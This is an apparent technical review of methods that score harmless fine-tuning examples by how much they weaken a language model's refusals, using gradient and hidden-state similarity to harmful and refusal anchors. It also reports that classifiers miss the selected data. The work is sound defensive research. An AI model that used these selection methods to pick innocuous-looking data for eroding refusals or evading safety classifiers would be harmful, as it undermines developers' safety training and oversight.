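# Predicting which harmless fine-tuning data will weaken a model's refusals: gradient and representation similarity

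## How harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals

Benign fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on harmless data, with no harmful intent. Companies routinely use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering medical questions or writing code. As a side effect, the model may start to answer some harmful requests that it used to refuse. Some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others. Several research groups have tried to find those examples before training by giving each one a risk score, a number meant to predict how much it will weaken refusals.

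### Refusals, fine-tuning and what a score measures

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then teach it to refuse harmful requests by training it on such requests paired with refusals, and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training favors the kind they prefer. This field uses "aligned model" in a narrow sense, to mean a language model that has had this refusal training.

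Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$. For each pair the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, and $T$ is the length of the response. The formula has no term for safety. Training lowers the loss on the pairs in the dataset, and any change in how the model handles other prompts, including harmful ones, is a side effect.

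The gradient of the loss on an example is a vector with one entry for each parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A hidden state, or representation, is the vector of activations at a given layer and token. Researchers usually compare two gradients or two hidden states by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

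Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It can vary widely depending on the judge that decides what counts as an answer. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used two judges on the same outputs. One counted every response that lacked a stock refusal phrase. The other was a GPT-3.5 model that rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted. For a model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 95.3% with the phrase-based judge and 65.8% with the GPT-3.5 judge.

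### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, each for one pass over widely used instruction datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks.

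To measure the result, Qi and colleagues wrote a test set of 330 harmful instructions, which later papers call HEx-PHI. It has 30 instructions for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the ASR below is the share of responses rated 5.

| Model | Training data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
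| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures differ for the same model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the rise comes from the fine-tuning.

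These increases are much smaller than those caused by openly harmful data. Five passes over 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But the benign runs used standard settings, including the recommended learning rate and batch size for Llama-2, so a well-meaning customer could have done the same. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than requests on other topics.

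Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its refusal training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Later evidence favors a more specific explanation, in which the model still recognizes that a request is harmful but complies anyway. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified two directions in the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct, one separating harmful from harmless prompts and the other separating harmful answers from refusals. After benign fine-tuning, the activations for harmful prompts moved only slightly along the first direction and considerably further along the second, toward compliance. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. That result comes from one model, but *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in three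 models that take speech as input, which refused less often but could still detect harm. Fine-tuning on harmless audio clips chosen for their similarity to harmful ones raised the share of harmful requests these models answered from single digits to as much as 87%.

### A few examples do much of the damage

The 2023 experiments treated each dataset as a whole. He and colleagues asked whether particular examples were responsible for weakening refusals. Their harmful reference data was Pure-Bad, 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers from the earlier study, and their test set was AdvBench, 520 harmful instructions that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. They first used keywords to remove entries from Alpaca and Dolly with harmful content or with a refusal as the answer.

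Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the AdvBench requests, according to the GPT-3.5 judge. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 13.0%. Training on 100 Alpaca examples with hidden states close to those of a few Pure-Bad examples raised it to 71.0%, slightly above the 65.8% from training on Pure-Bad itself. The random examples are the fair comparison because the number of examples and the training settings were the same. Training on all of Alpaca gave 34.6%, but that result is only loosely comparable because it used gentler settings, with one pass in large batches instead of five passes in small ones.

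The test set matters as much as the judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and tested it on several sets of harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 11.25% to 25% on DirectHarm4, which covers four topics that other researchers chose because fine-tuned models tend to comply with harmful requests about them. On HEx-PHI the ASR fell from 8.6% to 6.6%, so testing on that set alone would have suggested that the data was safe.

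### Why reading the data is not enough

The obvious precaution is to check the training data for harmful content. In 2023, automatic moderation tools missed most of it, even when it was openly harmful. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's moderation service, it flagged 17 of the instructions and 21 of the answers. Perspective, a toxicity scorer, flagged 4 instructions and 17 answers. Their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 examples, so a more capable model could catch open harm.

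Dedicated safety classifiers have since improved a good deal at that job, and it has not helped with harmless data. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, picked 100 benign examples with a score that uses no harmful reference data at all. They then gave these examples, and a set of 100 harmful ones, to three classifiers:

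| Classifier | Harmful examples flagged | Selected benign examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 91 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GraniteGuard | 94 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| WildGuard | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Perspective and the OpenAI moderation service also gave the benign examples far lower toxicity scores and far fewer flags than the harmful set. Yet training on either set made Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses about equally harmful. On HEx-PHI, their average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.47 after training on the 100 selected Alpaca examples, 3.55 after training on purely harmful examples, and 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples.

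The zeros arise partly because Guan and colleagues removed openly harmful entries by keyword before they selected anything, but a careful developer would do the same. The classifiers assess only a text's content, and these texts contain nothing harmful, so their results were correct. The risk comes from how training on a text changes a particular model, which can't be determined from the text alone. Li and colleagues make the same point about LlamaGuard, MD-Judge and OpenAI's service, which were designed to flag clearly harmful content. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) concludes that this kind of damage is much harder to prevent than an attack with openly harmful data.

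Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, found that selecting data for quality removes many openly harmful samples but keeps some high-quality ones that still weaken refusals.

### Ranking examples before training, and testing the ranking

Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune an aligned model on 50,000 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, the model still refuses normally, so its outputs don't reveal the risk. Measuring each example's effect directly would mean training the model with and without that example and testing it on harmful requests each time. This would take tens of thousands of training runs, and the effect of a single example may be too small to detect. A risk score avoids these runs by estimating the risk from the model before fine-tuning, usually using the example's gradient or hidden state.

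The developer only needs the scores to rank the examples. How much the attack success rate rises depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of examples, which are not properties of any single example. Researchers check the ranking in three ways, and a scoring method can do well on one check and poorly on another.

The most common check is to train one model on only the top-scored examples and another on equally many random ones, then compare their ASRs. He and colleagues got their 71.0% for top-scored examples and 13.0% for random ones this way. A large gap is good evidence that the top of the list contains damaging examples, but it doesn't show whether the rest is ranked correctly. For example, one of their scores ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples. Training on the top 100 produced an ASR of 46.6%, far above random, but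 training on the bottom 100, which should have been the safest, produced 53.1%.

A quintile test guards against this. Researchers sort the dataset by score, cut it into five equal parts, train a separate model on each part and check whether the ASR falls from the part ranked riskiest to the part ranked safest. This shows whether the middle of the ranking is informative, which matters when choosing a cutoff. The test needs repeated runs to be convincing, because neighboring parts could easily swap places by chance. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the ASR after training on 100 random Alpaca examples had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points over five runs.

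The remaining check, and the closest to real screening, is to remove the top-scored examples and train on the rest. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of several task datasets, dropped the 2,000 that their score ranked as riskiest, and fine-tuned on the other 8,000. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the ASR on DirectHarm4 was 22% with a coding dataset, against 28% for the random baseline, and 28.75% with a medical dataset, against 29.25%. The difference was much larger when they trained the same model on only the 1,000 top-scored Alpaca examples, which gave an ASR on DirectHarm4 of 52%, against 25% for random ones.

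Some of that contrast arises because the removal experiments used other datasets, another judge (GPT-4o in place of LlamaGuard 3) and a LoRA on fewer of the model's weights. But removal is also harder because most of the data stays in, and ordinary examples weaken refusals too, as the random samples show. Li and colleagues concede that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, and they suggest combining it with fine-tuning methods that protect refusals during training.

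## Comparing training gradients with those of harmful examples

The gradient of an example's loss determines the direction in which training on that example changes the model's weights. He et al. therefore scored the risk of each harmless example by comparing its gradient with those of a few harmful examples, a method they called gradient matching. They reasoned that data which makes harmful answers more likely will probably weaken refusals. The same paper also compares hidden states, which takes much less computation but is less directly related to what training does.

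### How a step on one example changes the loss on another

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one training step on a benign example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$. Under plain gradient descent the new parameters are

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(z; \theta)$$

Now let $z'$ be a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. The model did not train on $z'$, but its loss on $z'$ changes anyway, because the same parameters produce both responses. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good estimate of the new loss by treating the loss as a straight line near $\theta$:

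$$\ell(z'; \theta') \approx \ell(z'; \theta) + \langle \nabla \ell(z'; \theta),\ \theta' - \theta \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product (dot product). By the first equation, $\theta' - \theta$ equals $-\eta \nabla \ell(z; \theta)$, and substituting this gives

$$\ell(z'; \theta) - \ell(z'; \theta') \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla \ell(z; \theta),\ \nabla \ell(z'; \theta) \rangle$$

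One step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. The harmful answer becomes more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the loss is a negative log probability, a drop of 0.1 multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by about 1.1. The error grows with the square of the step's length, so the estimate is less accurate at higher learning rates.

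This result comes from TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to find which training examples were responsible for a given prediction. TracIn adds up the inner products over every step in which the model trained on $z$. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usable version adds them up over a few saved checkpoints. On a network of 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, the one-step formula's estimates of the change in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. But that network was trained with low learning rates and large batches, which suit the approximation, and a language model with billions of parameters is a much harder case.

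*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to instruction data. Given a handful of examples of a particular skill, it tries to pick the 5% of about 270,000 training examples that would most improve that skill. Gradient matching, from *What is in Your Safe Data?*, which Xia also co-wrote, is a simplified version of LESS in which the skill is answering harmful requests.

The simplifications affect how far the score can be trusted. Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of earlier gradients. Xia and colleagues included this rescaling in their formula. They got the running averages by briefly training the model on a random 5% of the data, and then scored examples at several checkpoints from that run. He and colleagues instead assumed plain gradient descent and computed gradients only once, on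 the aligned model before any fine-tuning.

He and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 steps (five passes over 100 examples, in batches of 20), but the score directly describes only the first. Each step also averages the gradients of 20 examples, while the formula treats one example at a time. Gradient matching uses just one checkpoint, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that even TracIn can lose accuracy by looking only at selected checkpoints. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only some of the effects of training and suggest using more checkpoints in future work.

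### Turning the formula into a score

The formula requires harmful examples as $z'$. He et al. sorted the 100 Pure-Bad examples into categories of harm and randomly drew ten request-answer pairs from one category, illegal activities, to form the harmful anchor set. The simplest score for a benign example is the inner product of its gradient with the gradients of the anchors. In practice, this score needed three adjustments.

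The raw inner product favored short responses, and the examples it selected made little intuitive sense. Xia and colleagues had found the same problem. They averaged the loss over a response's tokens, which tends to produce larger gradients for shorter responses, so short responses get large inner products mostly because of the gradient's size rather than its direction. Both groups divided each gradient by its norm before taking the inner product, which gives the cosine similarity. The normalized score no longer estimates how much the loss will fall, because two examples whose gradients point the same way get the same score even if one would change the model ten times as much.

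He and colleagues also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each response, so nothing after the tenth token affects the score. An aligned model's opening words usually show whether it is going to refuse, for instance with "I'm sorry, but", and they found that gradients from these tokens were more informative. Zhang and colleagues object that the signals responsible for weakening refusals often lie further into the response. Their evidence is that the score selected less damaging data than their own method did, but this could have other causes because the two methods also differ in nearly everything else. Newer work tends to use more of the text. For example, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compute gradients over the whole response in *Follow the Gradient*.

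The remaining adjustment concerns cost. A gradient over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion entries, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing one for each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples would take more than 700 terabytes. He and colleagues therefore averaged the anchors' gradients into a single vector:

$$g_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{z' \in D_{\text{harmful}}} g(z')$$

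Here $g(z')$ is the normalized gradient of an anchor and $D_{\text{harmful}}$ is the anchor set. A program can now compute each candidate's gradient, take a single inner product with $g_{\text{harm}}$, and keep only the resulting number. Each candidate still needs its own backward pass to produce its gradient. Xia and colleagues instead made the gradients small enough to store. They computed gradients only for LoRA matrices, which in Llama-2-7B have less than 2% as many parameters as the model, and then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products. This let them reuse the gradients for new target skills.

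### Why harmful anchors alone ranked the data badly

Similarity to $g_{\text{harm}}$ alone ranked Alpaca badly, as the 100 examples ranked safest weakened refusals more than those ranked riskiest. He and colleagues also tested this score on Dolly. The table gives the mean ASR on AdvBench over five runs, as judged by GPT-3.5, with the standard deviation in parentheses, in percentage points.

| Dataset | 100 highest-scored | 100 random | 100 lowest-scored |
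|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 46.6% (17.2) | 13.0% (8.6) | 53.1% (10.5) |
| Dolly | 4.9% (1.2) | 8.2% (5.0) | 47.9% (16.1) |

On Dolly, the ranking was close to backwards. The examples ranked most dangerous did slightly less damage than random ones, and the examples ranked safest did roughly ten times as much damage as the ones ranked most dangerous. A developer who screened Dolly with this score would have removed harmless data and kept some of the most damaging examples. The researchers call the result unexpected and suggest only that some confounding factor must be involved.

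A plausible explanation is that the Taylor formula estimates how much more likely a harmful answer becomes, but whether the model gives that answer also depends on how likely a refusal is. Training on a benign example can make both the harmful answer and a refusal more likely, or it can make refusals much less likely while barely changing the probability of the harmful answer. Similarity to harmful anchors can't detect the second case.

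Another measurement in the same paper fits this explanation. Random benign examples had an average cosine similarity of −0.0395 with the harmful data (standard deviation 0.0032 over five samples). According to the formula, a training step on these examples should make harmful answers slightly less likely. Yet training on random Alpaca examples raises the ASR, so something other than similarity to harmful answers was weakening the refusals.

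### Bidirectional anchoring

He and colleagues fixed the ranking by adding refusals as a second set of anchors. They took the same ten harmful requests and paired them with safe responses from an aligned model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. They averaged these gradients into a vector $g_{\text{safe}}$ and scored each candidate by the difference between the two similarities:

$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

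They called this bidirectional anchoring. A high score means that the example's gradient resembles the gradients of harmful answers more than it resembles the gradients of refusals. Because the inner product is linear, the two terms combine into one:

$$s(z) = \langle g(z),\ g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

The score is therefore the inner product of the candidate's gradient with a single contrast vector, the harmful gradient minus the refusal gradient. The vector's length is the same for every candidate, so the score ranks candidates by their gradients' projections onto it. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the method as an inner product with one anchor. Including the refusals adds almost no computation, because a program subtracts the two average gradients only once, before it scores any candidates.

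The contrast vector also has a direct meaning in terms of probabilities. Let $a$ be a harmful answer to a request and $r$ a refusal of the same request. Applying the Taylor formula to each and subtracting gives

$$\text{change in } \log \frac{p(a)}{p(r)} \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla \ell(z),\ \nabla \ell(a) - \nabla \ell(r) \rangle$$

So, before normalization, the difference estimates how far one step on $z$ shifts the odds of answering rather than refusing. These odds are much closer to what the ASR measures than the probability of the harmful answer alone. After normalization, the difference tracks the shift less closely, because the gradients of the harmful answers and the refusals are rescaled by different amounts.

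### A worked example

Made-up gradients with only two entries can illustrate the effect. Suppose the harmful anchor is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the refusal anchor is $(0.8, -0.6)$. The anchors agree on the first entry, which might reflect the topic their requests share, and disagree on the second, which might reflect whether the response complies. Two benign candidates, A and B, have gradients $(0.96, -0.28)$ and $(-0.28, 0.96)$. All four vectors have length 1, so their inner products are cosine similarities.

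| Candidate | Similarity to harmful anchor | Similarity to refusal anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.936 | −0.336 |
| B | 0.352 | −0.800 | 1.152 |

A ranks as riskier than B on similarity to the harmful anchor alone (0.600 against 0.352). Subtracting similarity to the refusal anchor reverses the ranking, with B at 1.152 and A at −0.336. A resembles the harmful anchor only in the first entry, and it resembles the refusal anchor even more.

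The contrast vector is $(0.8, 0.6) - (0.8, -0.6) = (0, 1.2)$. The shared first entry cancels, so each candidate's score is 1.2 times its second entry, which again gives −0.336 for A and 1.152 for B.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.060 and the loss on the refusal by about 0.094, so refusing becomes slightly more likely relative to answering. A step on B lowers the loss on the harmful answer by only 0.035 but raises the loss on the refusal by 0.080, so the odds of a harmful answer relative to a refusal rise by about 12%.

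The shared part of the gradients cancels exactly only if the harmful and refusal anchors have equal weight. The default setup uses two sets of refusals, one of nearly identical stock refusals and one of more varied responses, such as explanations of why the model won't help. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* re-implemented the method with a weight of 1 on the harmful anchor and −1 on each refusal anchor. In the toy case, if both refusal anchors were $(0.8, -0.6)$, the contrast vector would become $(-0.8, 1.8)$. A candidate with gradient $(1, 0)$, which has nothing to do with complying or refusing, would then score −0.8 instead of 0. With these weights, whatever the harmful answers and refusals have in common counts as a sign of safety, which could change the ranking of real data.

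### Tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The 2024 tests of bidirectional anchoring used a model that Meta released in 2023, and later tests have been less favorable. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reran the score on three models and two datasets, and the ASR fell steadily from the group of examples scored riskiest to the group scored safest in only one of the six combinations. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that even Alpaca examples with gradients unlike those of harmful data badly weakened a newer Llama model's refusals.

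In the original experiments, He and colleagues trained all the model's parameters on 100 examples from each dataset, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and repeated this with five random seeds. For the random baseline, they drew a new sample of 100 examples for each run, so its standard deviation includes differences between samples. Besides Alpaca and Dolly, they used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. The table again shows the mean ASR on AdvBench, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

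| Dataset | 100 highest-scored | 100 random | 100 lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.5% (5.5) | 13.0% (8.6) | 3.8% (1.3) |
| Dolly | 53.3% (17.4) | 8.2% (5.0) | 17.5% (12.0) |
| GSM8K | 53.4% (4.0) | 41.0% (17.5) | 19.4% (16.0) |

The Alpaca result is the clearest. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scored examples did about as much damage as fine-tuning on the openly harmful Pure-Bad set, with an ASR of 95.8% (2.4) under the phrase-based judge. Fine-tuning on the lowest-scored examples left the model nearly as safe as before, with an ASR well below that of random data. Both ends of the ranking were therefore informative, which was not true with harmful anchors alone.

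On Dolly, the score identified examples that raise ASR but not the safest ones. The highest-scored examples gave an ASR more than six times that of random data. The spread between runs was wide, at 17.4 points, but the gap of 45 points is too large to blame on chance. The 100 lowest-scored examples, which should have been the safest, gave 17.5%, about twice the figure for random data. With standard deviations of 12.0 and 5.0, the two may not really differ, but there is no sign that the score identified the safest examples. A developer who kept only the lowest-scored examples would have done no better than picking at random.

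The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because even random math problems raised the ASR to 41.0%. The highest-scored problems gave an ASR 12 points higher, but the random runs had a standard deviation of 17.5 points, so a difference of this size over five runs could easily be chance. The lowest-scored problems gave less than half the ASR of random ones, which is better evidence that the score is somewhat informative, although these runs also varied a lot.

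He and colleagues also used GSM8K to check whether the safer data was still useful, testing each model on 500 math questions. The original model got 18.4% right. Training on random or highest-scored problems raised this to 21.0% in both cases (standard deviations 1.4 and 2.0), and training on the lowest-scored problems raised it to 19.2% (1.7). The researchers describe these results as similar and conclude that the score can find data that is still helpful but much less harmful. They may be right, but training on 100 examples improved the model by less than three points at best, and the lowest-scored problems produced under a third of that gain. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiment can't rule out that the safest examples also teach the least.

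### How much depends on the choice of anchors

All ten anchors in the main experiments concern illegal activities, whereas AdvBench covers several kinds of harm. He and colleagues concluded that a small set from one category is enough. They speculated that it may even work better than a broad one, because averaging gradients from many topics adds noise. But the AdvBench requests they print as examples include identity theft and credit card fraud, so part of the test was close to the anchors' topic.

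They repeated the selection with ten anchors about hate speech, and varied the kind of refusals used as the safe anchors:

| Refusal anchors | 100 highest-scored | 100 lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stock refusals | 34.8% (19.8) | 6.7% (3.2) |
| Varied safe responses | 24.1% (18.4) | 6.9% (4.9) |
| Both sets | 40.2% (12.2) | 11.1% (7.7) |

The highest-scored examples were again much more damaging than the lowest-scored. But the best result, 40.2%, was lower than the 66.5% for Alpaca and the 53.3% for Dolly with anchors about illegal activities. So the choice of category matters, and it isn't obvious how a developer should make it in advance.

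The researchers conclude that combining the two sets of refusals makes the ranking more useful and reliable, but the evidence for this is weak. The combined anchors found the most damaging examples, with the smallest spread between runs, though the differences between the rows are smaller than the standard deviations. The combined anchors also did worst at finding safe examples.

The number of anchors may matter more than the kind of refusal. In a further series of tests, the highest-scored examples gave an ASR of 54.8% with the default of ten harmful anchors and ten response tokens. With five anchors this fell to 17.1%, not much more than random data gave in the main tests. With ten anchors but only five response tokens, it was 44.8%. The lowest-scored examples gave about 6% in every case. These figures come without standard deviations, so the ten-point difference between five and ten tokens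 may mean little. The much larger drop with five anchors suggests that the average of a few harmful gradients can be a poor guide to the direction that matters, and that this mostly affects the highest-scored examples, which a developer would want to remove.

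## Comparing internal activations with those of harmful examples

A hidden state takes only a forward pass to compute and is much smaller than a gradient. Llama-2-7B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so storing one hidden state for each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples takes about 430 megabytes, compared with more than 700 terabytes for full gradients. However, a hidden state describes how the model processes a text, which only partly determines how training on that text changes the model. Partly for this reason, the earliest activation score ranked one dataset backwards, and later methods have tried to fix the problem.

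### Representation matching

He and colleagues called their activation score representation matching. They represented each example by the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the response. They hypothesized that a benign example close to harmful ones would push the model along a similar path during training. The anchors were again ten requests about illegal activities with harmful answers, and they included no refusals. For each anchor, He and colleagues took the benign examples with the highest cosine similarity, then pooled these lists into a training set of 100. Because the vectors are small, they could compare every candidate with each anchor instead of averaging the anchors first.

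The table compares the 100 examples selected this way with the 100 selected by bidirectional anchoring on gradients. It gives the ASR on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-3.5, after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. Standard deviations over five runs are in parentheses where He and colleagues report them.

| Dataset | Representation matching | Bidirectional anchoring | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 71.0% (2.0) | 66.5% (5.5) | 13.0% (8.6) |
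| Dolly | 31.8% (6.0) | 53.3% (17.4) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| GSM8K | 18.3% | 53.4% (4.0) | 41.0% (17.5) |

On Alpaca, the representation score found slightly more damaging examples than the gradient score, and its results varied less between runs. On Dolly, its selections did almost four times as much damage as random ones, but much less than the gradient score's. On the math problems in GSM8K, the ranking was backwards, with an ASR of 18.3% for the 100 problems closest to the harmful anchors and 47.3% for the 100 farthest away.

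The comparison in the table is not quite even, because the gradient score used refusal anchors and representation matching did not. Gradient matching with only harmful anchors also ranked Dolly backwards, so the lack of refusal anchors may explain some of representation matching's failure on GSM8K. But He and colleagues attribute the failure to the activations themselves, because activations don't necessarily correlate with the updates that training makes.

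### Why similar activations can lead to different updates

A single weight matrix shows where the two come apart. Suppose that at some token a layer multiplies its input activations $h$ by a matrix $W$. The backward pass produces an error vector $\delta$, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the matrix is the product $\delta h^\top$. For two examples, with $h$ and $\delta$ from one and $h'$ and $\delta'$ from the other, the inner product of these gradients splits into two factors:

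$$\langle \delta h^\top,\ \delta' h'^\top \rangle = (\delta \cdot \delta')\,(h \cdot h')$$

Representation matching measures something like the second factor. The first factor depends on the model's errors in predicting the next token, and it can be positive, negative or close to zero no matter how similar the activations are.

Two training examples might contain the same harmful request, one followed by a harmful answer and the other by a refusal. The activations at the last token of the request are identical, because the model has read the same text in both cases. If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the first word of the answer and 0.9 to the first word of the refusal, the error vector at the output (the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities) is $(0.1, 0.9) - (1, 0) = (-0.9, 0.9)$ for the answer and $(0.1, 0.9) - (0, 1) = (0.1, -0.1)$ for the refusal. The inner product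 of these vectors is −0.18, so the two training steps push the weights in opposite directions even though the activations match.

The step toward the refusal is also nine times smaller, because the model was already likely to refuse. In general, a model learns little from a response it would have given anyway, and a plain similarity score cannot account for this.

Another weakness of representation matching is that it uses the hidden state at only the last token of the response. Training sums the loss over the whole response, and by the last token the model has already made every prediction that counts toward it. That hidden state may summarize the text well, but it holds little direct information about the errors in those predictions.

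### Choosing the layer and adding refusals

In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li and colleagues introduce LARF, which instead takes hidden states from the layer where the model's refusals are most sensitive. It also compares each example with refusals as well as harmful answers.

To find the layer, Li and colleagues wrote 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as ones about "killing time". An aligned model refuses some of these by mistake, so the number of refusals shows how strongly its refusal mechanism is working. They then multiplied all the attention and feed-forward weights in one layer by $1 + \alpha$, counted the refusals, did the same with $1 - \alpha$, and took the difference $\Delta_l(\alpha)$. Each layer's sensitivity is

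$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\ 0.2\}} \frac{\Delta_l(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The researchers scaled weights by at most 20%, because larger changes made many layers behave erratically. They also skipped the layers before the 11th, because earlier work had found that they play little part in safety. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the 13th layer was the most sensitive, with $k = 370$. This means that either strengthening the layer's weights by 20% produced 74 more refusals out of 110 than weakening them by 20%, or the same comparison at 10% produced 37 more. The 13th layer was also the most sensitive in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, while in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was the 18th.

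The reference data consists of 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories of harm, paired once with harmful answers and once with refusals. LARF averages the hidden states at the end-of-text token over each set, giving $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$. A candidate with hidden state $r$ then gets the score

$$s = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

This method applies bidirectional anchoring to activations. Including refusals as reference examples improved the ranking here too. When Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to the harmful answers alone, the top 1,000 examples weakened Llama3's refusals less than the top 1,000 from the two-sided score, and the bottom 1,000 weakened them considerably more than the two-sided score's bottom 1,000.

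They also tested the choice of layer by ranking Alpaca separately at every layer from the 11th to the 31st and training Llama3 on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking. Training on the 13th layer's selection gave the highest ASR on all three test sets. The selections from the most sensitive layer overlapped little with those from other layers. Selections from the deepest layers, including the kind of final-layer state that representation matching uses, mostly resembled one another.

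Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on its reference data. Their 20 categories cover most of the harms in the test sets, so a developer may get somewhat worse results for a kind of harm that the references leave out.

### Subtracting the model's own answer

LARF doesn't account for how little a model learns from answers it would have given anyway. The projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper on persona vectors, addresses this. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, software generates responses that show a trait and responses that don't, using only a written description of the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two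 groups.

To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, the model first writes its own response $\hat{y}$ to the same prompt. With $a(x, y)$ as the activations at the chosen layer and $v$ as the persona vector, the score is

$$\text{projection difference} = v^\top \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, \hat{y}) \right]$$

Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3.0 on the vector and the model's own answer has 2.9. The difference is 0.1, so training on this example should hardly shift the model toward the trait. Another training answer has a projection of 1.5, but the model's own answer has −1.0, so the difference is 2.5. Without the subtraction, the first example would look twice as risky as the second.

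Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed how this score relates to the gradient methods. They started from influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. The behavior in this case is how far the activations on a test prompt point along $v$. The exact estimate involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is extremely expensive to handle for a large model. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves an inner product of two gradients, much like the one in TracIn. The chain rule then gives

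$$v^\top J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^\top\, \nabla_a \ell$$

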